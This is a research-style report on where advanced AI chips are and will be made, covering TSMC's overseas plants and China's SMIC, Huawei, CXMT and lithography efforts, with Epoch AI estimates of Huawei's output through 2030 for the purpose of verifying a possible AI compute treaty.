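TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than abroad, with 13 of its 20 new plants there. Its 2 nm process entered volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in late 2025. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node because production engineers need to work closely with the researchers who developed it.

The Taiwanese government also restricts which processes TSMC can use abroad. In late 2025 officials described an "N-2" rule, under which overseas plants may use only processes at least two generations behind the newest one in Taiwan. How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a generation, because TSMC improves each process several times. A14, the successor to its 2 nm process, is already on the roadmap for Arizona.

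So far, TSMC's own schedule has kept Arizona behind Taiwan by at least as long as the rule would require. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022 and will begin in Arizona nearly five years later. If the third Arizona plant opens in 2029, the gap for 2 nm will be about four years. Inspectors checking TSMC's newest chips would therefore need to visit only a few sites, all in Taiwan. But enforcing a training limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would also require inspecting plants that use older nodes, including the one already running in Arizona.

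### How long a plant takes

The table lists nine projects outside China and Taiwan to make chips at 7 nm or below. The first target is the date the company gave for volume production when it announced the plant or soon afterwards.

| Plant | Node | Announced | First target | Actual or latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 4 nm | May 2020 | 2024 | Late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second | 3 nm | December 2022 | 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
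| TSMC Arizona, third | 2 nm and A16 | April 2024 | By 2030 | By 2030 |
| Intel Arizona | 18A | March 2021 | 2024 | October 2025 |
| Intel Ohio | Not settled | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Samsung Taylor, first | 2 nm | November 2021 | Second half of 2024 | Trial run in late 2026 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second | 3 nm | February 2024 | End of 2027 | 2028 |
| Rapidus | 2 nm | November 2022 | 2027 | Year to March 2028; AI chips at least a year later |
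| Intel Magdeburg | Leading edge | March 2022 | 2027 | Cancelled in July 2025 |

The typical time from announcement to volume production is about five years, counting the cancelled project as one that never finishes. Only the first Arizona plant has met its original target date. Four projects have slipped by about a year, Samsung's by at least two years and Intel's in Ohio by at least five. Companies publicise plans more readily than cancellations, so the true record is probably somewhat worse.

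Several of the longest delays had more to do with customers than with construction. At TSMC's second Arizona plant, demand moved the schedule in both directions. TSMC (2022) first said it would start making 3 nm chips there in 2026, but by February 2025 it had moved the date to 2028. In January 2026 it brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports. A treaty that limited AI chips would remove much of that demand, and companies would probably slow their new plants without being ordered to.

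After its machines arrive, a company can take up to a year to test its production lines and increase output, according to *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (TrendForce, 2025). Inspectors who tracked deliveries of EUV machines would therefore learn of a new advanced plant well before it produced many chips.

### A chip made in Arizona

Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H100, still depends heavily on other countries even when it is made in America. TSMC has made Blackwell wafers in Phoenix since 2025. Each chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

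The Phoenix plant uses EUV machines from the Netherlands and other machines from American companies and from Tokyo Electron in Japan. TSMC has no packaging plant in the United States yet, so the wafers have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. Most of the HBM comes from South Korea. If a blockade closed Taiwan's ports, the plant could keep making logic dies, but Nvidia would have trouble turning them into finished chips.

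This dependence should weaken around 2028. TSMC's two American packaging plants could open by then, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging contractor, is building a plant nearby, and Intel offers an alternative packaging method called EMIB-T. Wei welcomed the competition in July 2026 because TSMC's shortage of packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth.

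Taiwan's packaging capacity is also growing. Qin and Yang (2026) report in *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* that TSMC is turning the small city of Taibao into one of the world's largest packaging bases. Most AI chips will probably still pass through Taiwan at the end of the decade, even if the United States can finish some of its own. This would help inspectors, who could compare the wafers that leave Arizona with those that reach the packaging plants.

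### National shares around 2030

Forecasts of how much advanced capacity will leave Taiwan vary widely. In their 2024 report, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association also projected that Taiwan would have 47% of capacity below 10 nm in 2032, the United States 28%, South Korea 9%, Europe 6%, Japan 5% and China 2%. The concentration index by country would fall from about 5,700 in 2022 to 3,100 in 2032, which is like going from 1.7 equal-sized countries to 3.2.

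Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, expected far less change. In January 2026 he estimated that capacity at 5 nm and below would split 85 to 15 between Taiwan and the United States in 2030, and 80 to 20 in 2036. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its own capacity at 2 nm and below would eventually be in Arizona, but it gave no date.

The forecasters had reasons to lean in opposite directions. The American trade body wanted to show that subsidies worked, while Kung had to reassure Taiwanese voters that the industry was not leaving. The 2024 projection predates Intel's cancellation in Germany and the latest delay in Ohio, but TSMC has also quadrupled its plans for Arizona since then. Given how long plants take to build, an American share of 15–25% in 2030 seems plausible, with Taiwan still well above half.

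The European Union's target is less plausible. Its 2023 Chips Act aimed for 20% of the world market for chips of all kinds by 2030, but in 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited the European Commission's own forecast of 11.7%.

The new plants will spread production across countries much more than across companies. TSMC, Samsung and Intel own every project in the table except Rapidus's. Elon Musk's planned Terafab complex could produce another new chipmaker, but The Korea Times reports that TSMC may rent part of it. Wei argues that newcomers can't shorten the five to seven years it takes to develop a new process, build the capacity and increase output. He has an interest in discouraging rivals, but Rapidus's difficulties support his claim. All these companies buy their EUV machines from ASML.

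### Would more host countries make a treaty harder?

These projects directly affect only one of the four ways the concentration could end, dispersal, and they increase it only slightly. Four places outside China already make logic chips of 7 nm or below in volume: Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Ireland. Japan should become the fifth before 2030. Counting HBM and advanced packaging adds a few more, such as Singapore, but the total is still far below the number of countries where the IAEA works.

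Each new host country would need its own arrangements for inspection, and perhaps a vote in its parliament. Japan would have to admit Chinese inspectors to plants that it subsidised partly out of fear of China. The United States would have similar objections in Arizona, particularly at Intel's site, since it has paid Intel to make chips for the armed forces. But it could open the Arizona plants to inspection without first settling Taiwan's legal status.

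Subsidies may be a bigger obstacle than the number of countries. Japan, for example, would lose money on Rapidus if the draft treaty's cap on AI chip output kept the plant from running at full capacity. American states that have attracted thousands of jobs would object too. Governments could compensate the companies or let them make other chips, but they would have to negotiate that as well.

Denying chips to a country would be about as easy as it is today. The countries hosting the new plants are American allies, and the plants need American and Dutch machines, so Washington would keep most of its influence over where the chips went. Spreading production could also help a treaty survive a war over Taiwan. If nearly all advanced chips came from the island, a war would cut off the supply and the inspectors' access, and every major power would have a strong reason to build replacement plants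 quickly and in secret.

A new site takes about five years, so almost every advanced plant outside China that could produce in volume before 2031 is already publicly known. Companies can expand existing sites and build packaging plants faster, but negotiators who started today could still list nearly all the places they would need to inspect.

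## What reports and teardowns show about China's own production

Negotiators could not draw up a comparable list for China. SMIC publishes no figure for its output of advanced chips, Huawei is not publicly traded, and the government has classified its main lithography project. Outsiders rely on evidence of uneven quality. Engineers can buy a phone, cut open its processor and measure the wiring under an electron microscope. This shows how SMIC made the chip, but not how many it made or discarded. Company accounts are reliable for totals but omit sensitive details. News agencies quote unnamed people whose claims nobody else can check, and equipment makers publish specifications for machines that no outsider has tested.

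The table gives the best evidence for each of the main claims as of December 2026.

| Claim | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| SMIC makes chips on N+3, an improved 7 nm-class process | Teardowns of phones on sale |
| SMIC can process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month | An analysts' estimate from September 2025 |
| Hua Hong is preparing a 7 nm line | Unnamed people quoted by Reuters |
| Huawei has its own chip plants | Analysts, and unnamed people quoted by the Financial Times |
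| CXMT is starting to make HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM | Unnamed people quoted by Reuters |
| Aishengna is building immersion DUV machines | Unnamed people, with some support from corporate records |
| A prototype in Shenzhen generates EUV light | Unnamed people quoted by Reuters |
| Langdao's EUV light source produces over 15 watts | The maker's own specification |

### SMIC's N+3 process

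SMIC has published no roadmap that mentions its N+3 process. The evidence for it comes from the Kirin 9030 processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process by measuring the chip, and described it as a scaled-down version of SMIC's earlier 7 nm-class process, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Pro version of the chip at a new SemiAnalysis laboratory and published more of the numbers. They calculated that N+3 has a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses some EUV. By the same measure, TSMC's 5 nm process has about 138 million, so N+3 is around 18% less dense, which agrees with the other teardown.

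The measurements also show how SMIC managed without EUV. The finest wiring on the chip repeats every 32.5 nm. An immersion machine can't make lines that close together by doubling them once, so SMIC has to double them twice. TSMC needs only one doubling for the finest wiring on N6. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC achieves its density with a process that is more complex, more expensive and harder to control.

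The Kirin 9030 is also inefficient. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to Huawei's designs and partly to the manufacturing process. A similar gap in a data centre would raise electricity bills.

A phone processor is easier to manufacture than an AI chip. The Kirin 9030 covers about 1.4 square centimetres, compared with about 8 for the H100, so each die is less likely to contain a defect. At a defect density that left only 20% of H100-sized dies intact, about 76% of the phone processors would still work. The teardowns are therefore conclusive evidence of which process SMIC used, but they provide little evidence about whether it can make large AI dies cheaply on that process.

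SMIC can probably still make its chips denser. Ahmad and Wagner think it could reach roughly the density of TSMC's 5 nm process with immersion DUV alone, although the changes would together be harder than the step to N+3. Huawei is also stacking dies. Photographs by the analysts Kurnal Insights show that its Kirin 9050 Pro, from October 2026, consists of two dies of 121 square millimetres, one for computing and one for memory, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為麒麟9050 Pro拆開後被發現「此事」…分析機構稱是工程挑戰*. The photographs are good evidence of the stacking, but the claim that SMIC made one die on N+3 and the other on the older N+2 is less well supported because it comes from a leaker. Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones, possibly because many of the stacked chips fail.

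### Advanced capacity at SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei

SMIC had the capacity to process 1.117 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026 and was using 97.3% of it, according to company accounts reported in 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That equals about 496,000 of the 12-inch wafers that foundries use for advanced chips, but most of the capacity is for older nodes. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If the figure for 2026 is right, about an eighth of SMIC's capacity is advanced. SemiAnalysis called its estimate conservative, but it is now more than a year old and predates the first phones with N+3 chips.

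SMIC's remarks about AI demand are weak evidence about China's production of AI processors. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said that orders for AI-related chips had grown faster than he expected, but his examples were power chips, specialty memory and controllers, none of which are AI processors (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

The evidence for a second 7 nm foundry is thinner. In March 2026, Reuters cited unnamed people as saying that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was preparing a 7 nm process at its Fab 6 in Shanghai. TrendForce's *Korean Expert Predicts "Chinese ASML" by 2030* (2026) relays the report that Huali was aiming for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, with help from SiCarrier, a Chinese equipment maker with ties to Huawei, and that the AI chip designer Biren was preparing a prototype there. Ahmad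 and Wagner add that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. If so, Hua Hong could start with a process that already works.

Hua Hong has not hinted publicly at a 7 nm line. *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand* (Feng, 2026) quotes chairman Peng Bai calling the company a specialty foundry and naming microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips as the products in demand. A company that feared American sanctions would have good reason not to mention a 7 nm line, so his silence is weak evidence either way. A teardown of a Biren chip from Fab 6 would show whether the fab makes 7 nm chips.

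Huawei's own plants are the hardest to assess. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It also cites reports that these plants could outproduce SMIC in 2026. This evidence is mostly about machine purchases, so it is a weaker guide to how many chips the plants make. Some lines seem to be running, since people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Huawei was testing a Chinese lithography machine on them.

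SemiAnalysis describes a growing network of shell companies around Huawei's chip business. An inspector working from company names could easily miss a plant. On this evidence, advanced production in China is spreading from one company to two or three, which would still be few enough to monitor if China declared every plant.

Huawei's sales of AI chips are a poor guide to what Chinese plants can produce. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls, and used them in many of the AI chips it sold in 2024 and 2025. China had also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM abroad. Samsung supplied seven million of them in the month between the United States announcing controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. SemiAnalysis expected both stockpiles to run out by about mid-2026.

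### CXMT and high-bandwidth memory

CXMT makes good ordinary memory. Ahmad and Wagner found its DRAM, packaged in November 2025, in some of the Mate 80 phones they bought and Samsung's DRAM in others. CXMT earned 10% of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

The same article carries a Reuters report from 28 October 2026 on CXMT's entry into HBM. Two unnamed people said that CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese AI chip designers. One of the two people expected limited production to begin within two months. 20% to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

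Stacking explains how yields can be so low. Suppose a stack has eight layers, and one bad layer or connection ruins it. If each layer succeeds 84% of the time, about a quarter of stacks work (0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25). At 96% per layer, 72% work. On this simplified account, CXMT would need to cut its failures per layer from about 16% to 4% to match SK Hynix.

Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* relays a similar report from The Information that Alibaba's chip division and the designer Cambricon are testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı* gives a yield of 25% to 30% for CXMT's older HBM3, but it retells another press report and may rely on the same sources.

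The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence than any of these figures. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory costs rose, and some Chinese buyers were paying several times the normal price for smuggled HBM. CXMT would be unlikely to start producing HBM while discarding most of its output if its customers had a better source. Of the parts China needs for self-sufficiency in AI chips, HBM still looks like the one it is furthest from making in quantity.

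### Lithography machines since 2025

Reports of a Chinese EUV machine began before there was much evidence for one. In 2025, sources told EENews Europe that Huawei could begin trial production with an EUV machine in Dongguan in the second quarter and was aiming for full-scale manufacturing in 2026. TrendForce has since cited the story. There is no public sign that either trial production or full-scale manufacturing has happened.

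Reuters published a much more detailed account in December 2025, which Jacobs retells in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. People familiar with the project said that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and generated EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The team used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand and from Nikon and Canon machines. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A year later, nobody had publicly reported a working chip.

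On 27 July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun building immersion DUV machines and planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. Reuters then identified the company as Aishengna, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. Reuters' source said that Aishengna had taken over teams from SMEE, China's established lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to SiCarrier. Corporate records support part of this account. They show that Aishengna was established in August 2023, has 7 billion yuan in registered capital from two state-owned shareholders, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

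The accounts differ on how far along the machines are. The Information's sources expected SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT to receive them during 2026, and Reuters' source said they needed more testing. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that plants were testing them for 28 nm chips. These reports are compatible if the machines were on site but not yet used in production.

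Reuters called this mass production, though it involves only five machines. If Aishengna keeps to its plan, it will have built about 25 by the end of 2027. China already has roughly 1,400 ASML DUV machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin*. China's plants would therefore still depend almost entirely on imported machines, and on the spare parts and servicing that keep them running.

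In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Huawei was funding and coordinating China's lithography suppliers, and that SMIC was also testing the machine that Huawei had on its lines. Yuliangsheng had helped develop the machine, so it is probably the same design as Aishengna's or a close relative. The newspaper also reported that the machine's projection lenses came from Germany's Zeiss, which told it that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report, which relies on unnamed sources. If the report is accurate, the supply of these lenses may limit how many machines China can build until it can make the lenses itself.

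In October, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, as the Russian site iXBT reported in *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). His statement confirmed on the record that the effort existed, but it did not confirm any of the details in Reuters' account.

At an industry fair in Shanghai, the start-up Langdao, which some reports call Landau Flint, exhibited an EUV light source but did not switch it on. Former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory founded the company in 2024, and its investors include SMIC's investment arm. Its staff estimated that series production was three to five years away, according to iXBT's *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026).

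The most recent report is from November 2026, when SMEE showed a model of a dry lithography machine. This much older technology has no water layer and uses longer wavelengths of light than immersion DUV. Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports the company's claim that such machines have processed more than 10 million wafers in Chinese plants and are operational more than 92% of the time. The claim comes from the maker through state media, but it gives an idea of the record a plant would want to see before relying on Aishengna's machines.

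### Why 15 watts is far from 250

Langdao says its source produces more than 15 watts of EUV light. ASML has sold production machines with sources of about 250 watts since 2018 or 2019, and its newer sources are much more powerful. The gap is much larger than the factor of 17 between these figures, because the two companies appear to measure the light in different places.

Both sources fire a laser at tiny drops of molten metal, which turn into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. The light leaves the plasma in all directions, and a curved mirror directs some of it to a point called the intermediate focus, where it enters the rest of the machine. ASML quotes the power at that point. Langdao hasn't said where it measured its 15 watts, but Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* presumes it was at the plasma, since the company hasn't demonstrated a complete light-collection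 system. Langdao's other figures fit this reading. It uses a 1,000-watt laser and claims to convert a little over 2% of the energy into EUV, which would give about 20 watts before any mirror.

If a third of the light reached the intermediate focus, Langdao's source would deliver 5 watts there, one-fiftieth of ASML's 250. The light then reflects off about ten more mirrors and the mask, losing at least 30% each time, so about 2% reaches the wafer (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). That would be about 5 watts from ASML's source and 0.1 watts from Langdao's. If light were the only limit, a machine that exposed 125 wafers an hour with ASML's source would expose two or three with Langdao's.

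Raising the power is difficult. At Langdao's conversion rate and with the same collection losses, 250 watts would require a laser of about 37,500 watts. The droplets would also have to arrive precisely, and metal debris would have to be kept off the collecting mirror. Cymer, the American company that developed ASML's source, had 11 watts in 2012 and took about six years to reach 125–150 watts, according to Tom's Hardware. Langdao may be faster because it knows which approach worked, but it is probably starting from less than Cymer had in 2012. Its source could be useful sooner for developing mirrors, light-sensitive resist and mask inspection.

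### From a prototype to a machine that a plant can rely on

Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs mirrors accurate to a small fraction of the 13.5 nm wavelength, and Zeiss takes months to make and align a set. According to Jacobs, a state institute in Changchun fed EUV light into a working optical system in early 2025, but one of Reuters' sources said it was still well behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency. The machine also needs stages that move the wafer and mask at high speed and stop within a few nanometres of the right place.

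Reliability takes longer to demonstrate than any of these. Langdao claims that its source can run nonstop for over 100 hours, which would be impressive for a prototype, but a chip plant runs around the clock all year. An engineer can get one good wafer from a prototype by adjusting it for a week, but a plant has to print thousands with the same settings, and an hour's stoppage at one machine can hold up wafers that have already spent two months in production. JP Morgan's analysts made the same objection to Aishengna's immersion machines in July 2026, listing yield, throughput, reliability and overlay (how accurately each layer lines up with the last) as the qualities that matter over thousands of wafers.

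Success at 28 nm would not carry over directly to AI chips because of overlay, the alignment between exposures. A plant can print most layers of a 28 nm chip with one exposure each. On N+3, SMIC builds up the finest patterns in several steps, so small alignment errors add up. Aishengna could sell useful machines for car chips years before SMIC would trust one with the critical layers of an AI chip. Even so, plants could use Aishengna's machines for older products and move their ASML machines to advanced ones.

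China also depends on foreign suppliers for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in chipmaking. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the kind that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Japanese companies make most of it, and it spoils in storage, so China cannot stockpile it for years as it has stockpiled machines. Even if China had its own immersion machine, Japan could therefore still slow Chinese production, at least until Chinese photoresist improved.

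Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, told Korea JoongAng Daily that ASML's real strength is its close work with suppliers and leading customers. A new machine improves when demanding customers use it and report what goes wrong, but no chipmaker wants to risk its output on an untried machine. Huawei may be able to solve this problem, because it can pay the equipment makers, test their machines in its own plants and press SMIC to test them too. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, described Huawei's role to the Financial Times as project management. That role is one of the better reasons to expect China's progress to speed up.

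### Secrecy and publicity

Secrecy has made outsiders underestimate China. The Shenzhen project gave former ASML engineers false names and identity cards, and even inside Huawei few people knew its full scope. In 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to build such a machine, but the Shenzhen team apparently completed its prototype that same year. Teardowns also lag production, because chips go on sale months after SMIC makes them. Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process* notes that China put TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities in October 2025. That may make teardowns harder.

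The desire for publicity, by contrast, gives companies a reason to overstate how much of their production is domestic. Langdao is a young company raising money, and it has not explained whether its claim of 90% domestic components refers to their number or their value. Huawei announced in September 2026 that its new phone chip contained no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). That claim covers only parts, so the chip could still have been made on foreign machines.

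Huawei's promise to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 is more subtly misleading, because it counts the transistors in every stacked layer but counts the area only once. Ahmad and Wagner applied this method to an AMD chip due in 2026 and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre, while Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million.

Foreign analysts have interests too. SemiAnalysis published its estimates of Huawei's production in an article that argued for tighter export controls, and its laboratory competes with TechInsights. Both companies measured the same family of chips made on N+3, and their results agree.

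The projects with the most publicity are not necessarily the most advanced. A start-up that wants investors has to show its light source, while the Shenzhen team is under orders to say nothing, so Langdao's 15 watts may not be the limit of what China can do. For chips already in production, teardowns leave little doubt about the process used, but no filing, leak or teardown shows how many finished AI chips there are, so researchers have to estimate the number from wafers, yields and memory.

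## Models of how many AI chips China can make by 2030

An AI chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging capacity, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Researchers therefore estimate how many chips a country can make by calculating how many its supply of each input would allow and taking the lowest number.

The number of AI chips China can make from its supply of logic dies is the number of wafers times dies per wafer times yield, divided by the logic dies in each chip. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip in 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a 12-inch wafer has room for roughly 140 of them. If 40% of the dies worked, one wafer would be enough for 28 chips. SMIC, with perhaps 60,000 advanced wafers a month, could then supply the logic dies for about 20 million Ascends a year if it used all those wafers for them, or about 5 million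 if it used a quarter.

Memory supply allows far fewer chips. Epoch AI's model of Huawei's production, probably the most detailed public one, assumes that CXMT put 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025 and would put in 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. That is only about 100,000 wafers, compared with 360,000 for a full year at the December 2026 rate.

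Most of the memory on those wafers never reaches an AI chip. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that CXMT's yield on HBM3 is about 35% for making the dies and 70% for stacking and packaging them, or roughly 25% overall. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, plus all the HBM from XMC, a smaller Chinese producer, and estimates that this would be enough for about 240,000 chips.

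The model has no separate limit for packaging. Epoch AI assumes that HBM runs out first, and says its figures for Chinese-made HBM would be upper bounds if something else ran out sooner. Reasonable evidence supports this assumption. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese negotiators in the 2025 trade talks asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

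The last step converts chips to H100e by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. An Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51 H100e. The older Ascend 910C has no built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic, so the comparison uses 16-bit speeds and gives about 0.77 H100e.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. The last column of the table applies the conversion rates above.

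| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Cheaper memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The column adds up to 870,000 H100e, close to the model's own total of 880,000. Nvidia would make 5.9 million chips in the same year, with a total computing power of 23 million H100e. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, with less than 4% as much total computing power. Even at the extremes of the model's confidence intervals, that figure would be no more than 6%.

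About a seventh of Huawei's H100e would come from chips with Chinese-made HBM, and more than two-fifths from chips with foreign HBM. The rest would come from the 950PR, which uses memory similar to the kind in phones. That memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Each 950PR counts for as many H100e as a 950DT, although it is less useful for training.

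The figure of 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, not from the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which matches the model's total. The match is weaker support for the model than it looks, because half of the model's total also comes from Huawei's plans.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said who made its own HBM. Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

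Peak speed also overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as the H100. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese companies use it.

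### Stockpiled and smuggled memory

The estimate for the 910C depends on how much foreign HBM Huawei had left. Epoch AI starts from the 13 million stacks that China bought before the American controls took effect. At 16 gigabytes each, they held 208 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI assigns 80% of this, or 166 million, to Huawei. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million gigabytes, allowing for a fifth lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million, approximately, would be enough for 280,000 910Cs.

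The size of Huawei's remaining stockpile depends heavily on its share of the stacks. If Huawei got 90% of them, it would have enough left for about 410,000 chips, and if it got 70%, only about 150,000. In either case the stockpile runs out by the end of 2026, so this uncertainty hardly affects estimates for later years.

Smuggling is harder to estimate and could continue. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that analysts suspect of supplying HBM to China. It counted revenue above the usual level as HBM sales and divided that amount by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. This gave enough memory for about 150,000 chips in 2025 and 80,000 in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. If buyers paid $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory.

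SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that the two companies had shipped HBM to China attached to non-functional chips. SemiAnalysis believed the trade had stopped after it publicized the shipments. Wang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Chinese companies get HBM through foreign offices and partners in third countries. According to the same report, they also import partly assembled modules that exporters may still legally ship, then remove the HBM and attach it to Chinese chips. A worldwide memory shortage makes these routes expensive and gives Korean and American suppliers less reason to risk breaking the controls.

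### The gap to Nvidia in 2028

For later years, Epoch AI counts only Chinese-made HBM. It assumes that CXMT will use 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall to 65%, as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others need more. On these assumptions, Huawei would make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

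The figure of 1 million H100e for 2028 counts only Huawei chips made with Chinese HBM, leaving out those that use smuggled HBM or cheaper memory. The comparable figure for 2026 is 120,000 H100e, so in the model, output from Chinese HBM grows about eightfold in two years.

The gap to Nvidia is the product of two ratios. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much computing power in total. In 2028 the ratios are 11 and 9, which makes the gap about 100 times. Memory supply explains most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 the weaker chips matter nearly as much.

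The second ratio is uncertain because it depends on the memory of Rubin Ultra, the chip that would make up most of Nvidia's output in 2028. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 gigabytes, but early reports put the figure at one terabyte. With a terabyte per chip, Nvidia would make far fewer chips from the same HBM, and the ratio would fall from 9 to between 2 and 5, depending on the chip's speed.

Part of the ratio comes from Huawei's designs. The model implies that Huawei's 2028 chips will have about 280 gigabytes of memory per H100e, compared with 190 for the 950DT in 2026 and 80 for the H100 itself. Large memories are useful for running AI models, but a government that mainly wanted training capacity could have Huawei make more chips with less HBM in each.

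Epoch AI also tested a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100e, equal to 11% of Nvidia's output. The case is deliberately implausible, because the memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. Smuggling a tenth as much, for around $4 billion, would still double what Huawei could make without smuggling.

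### A high case for 2030

China's memory industry should keep growing after 2028. Some analysts expect Chinese companies to have capacity for 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030. For an optimistic case, Epoch AI raised this to 2 million and assumed that 30% would go to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia makes in 2028.

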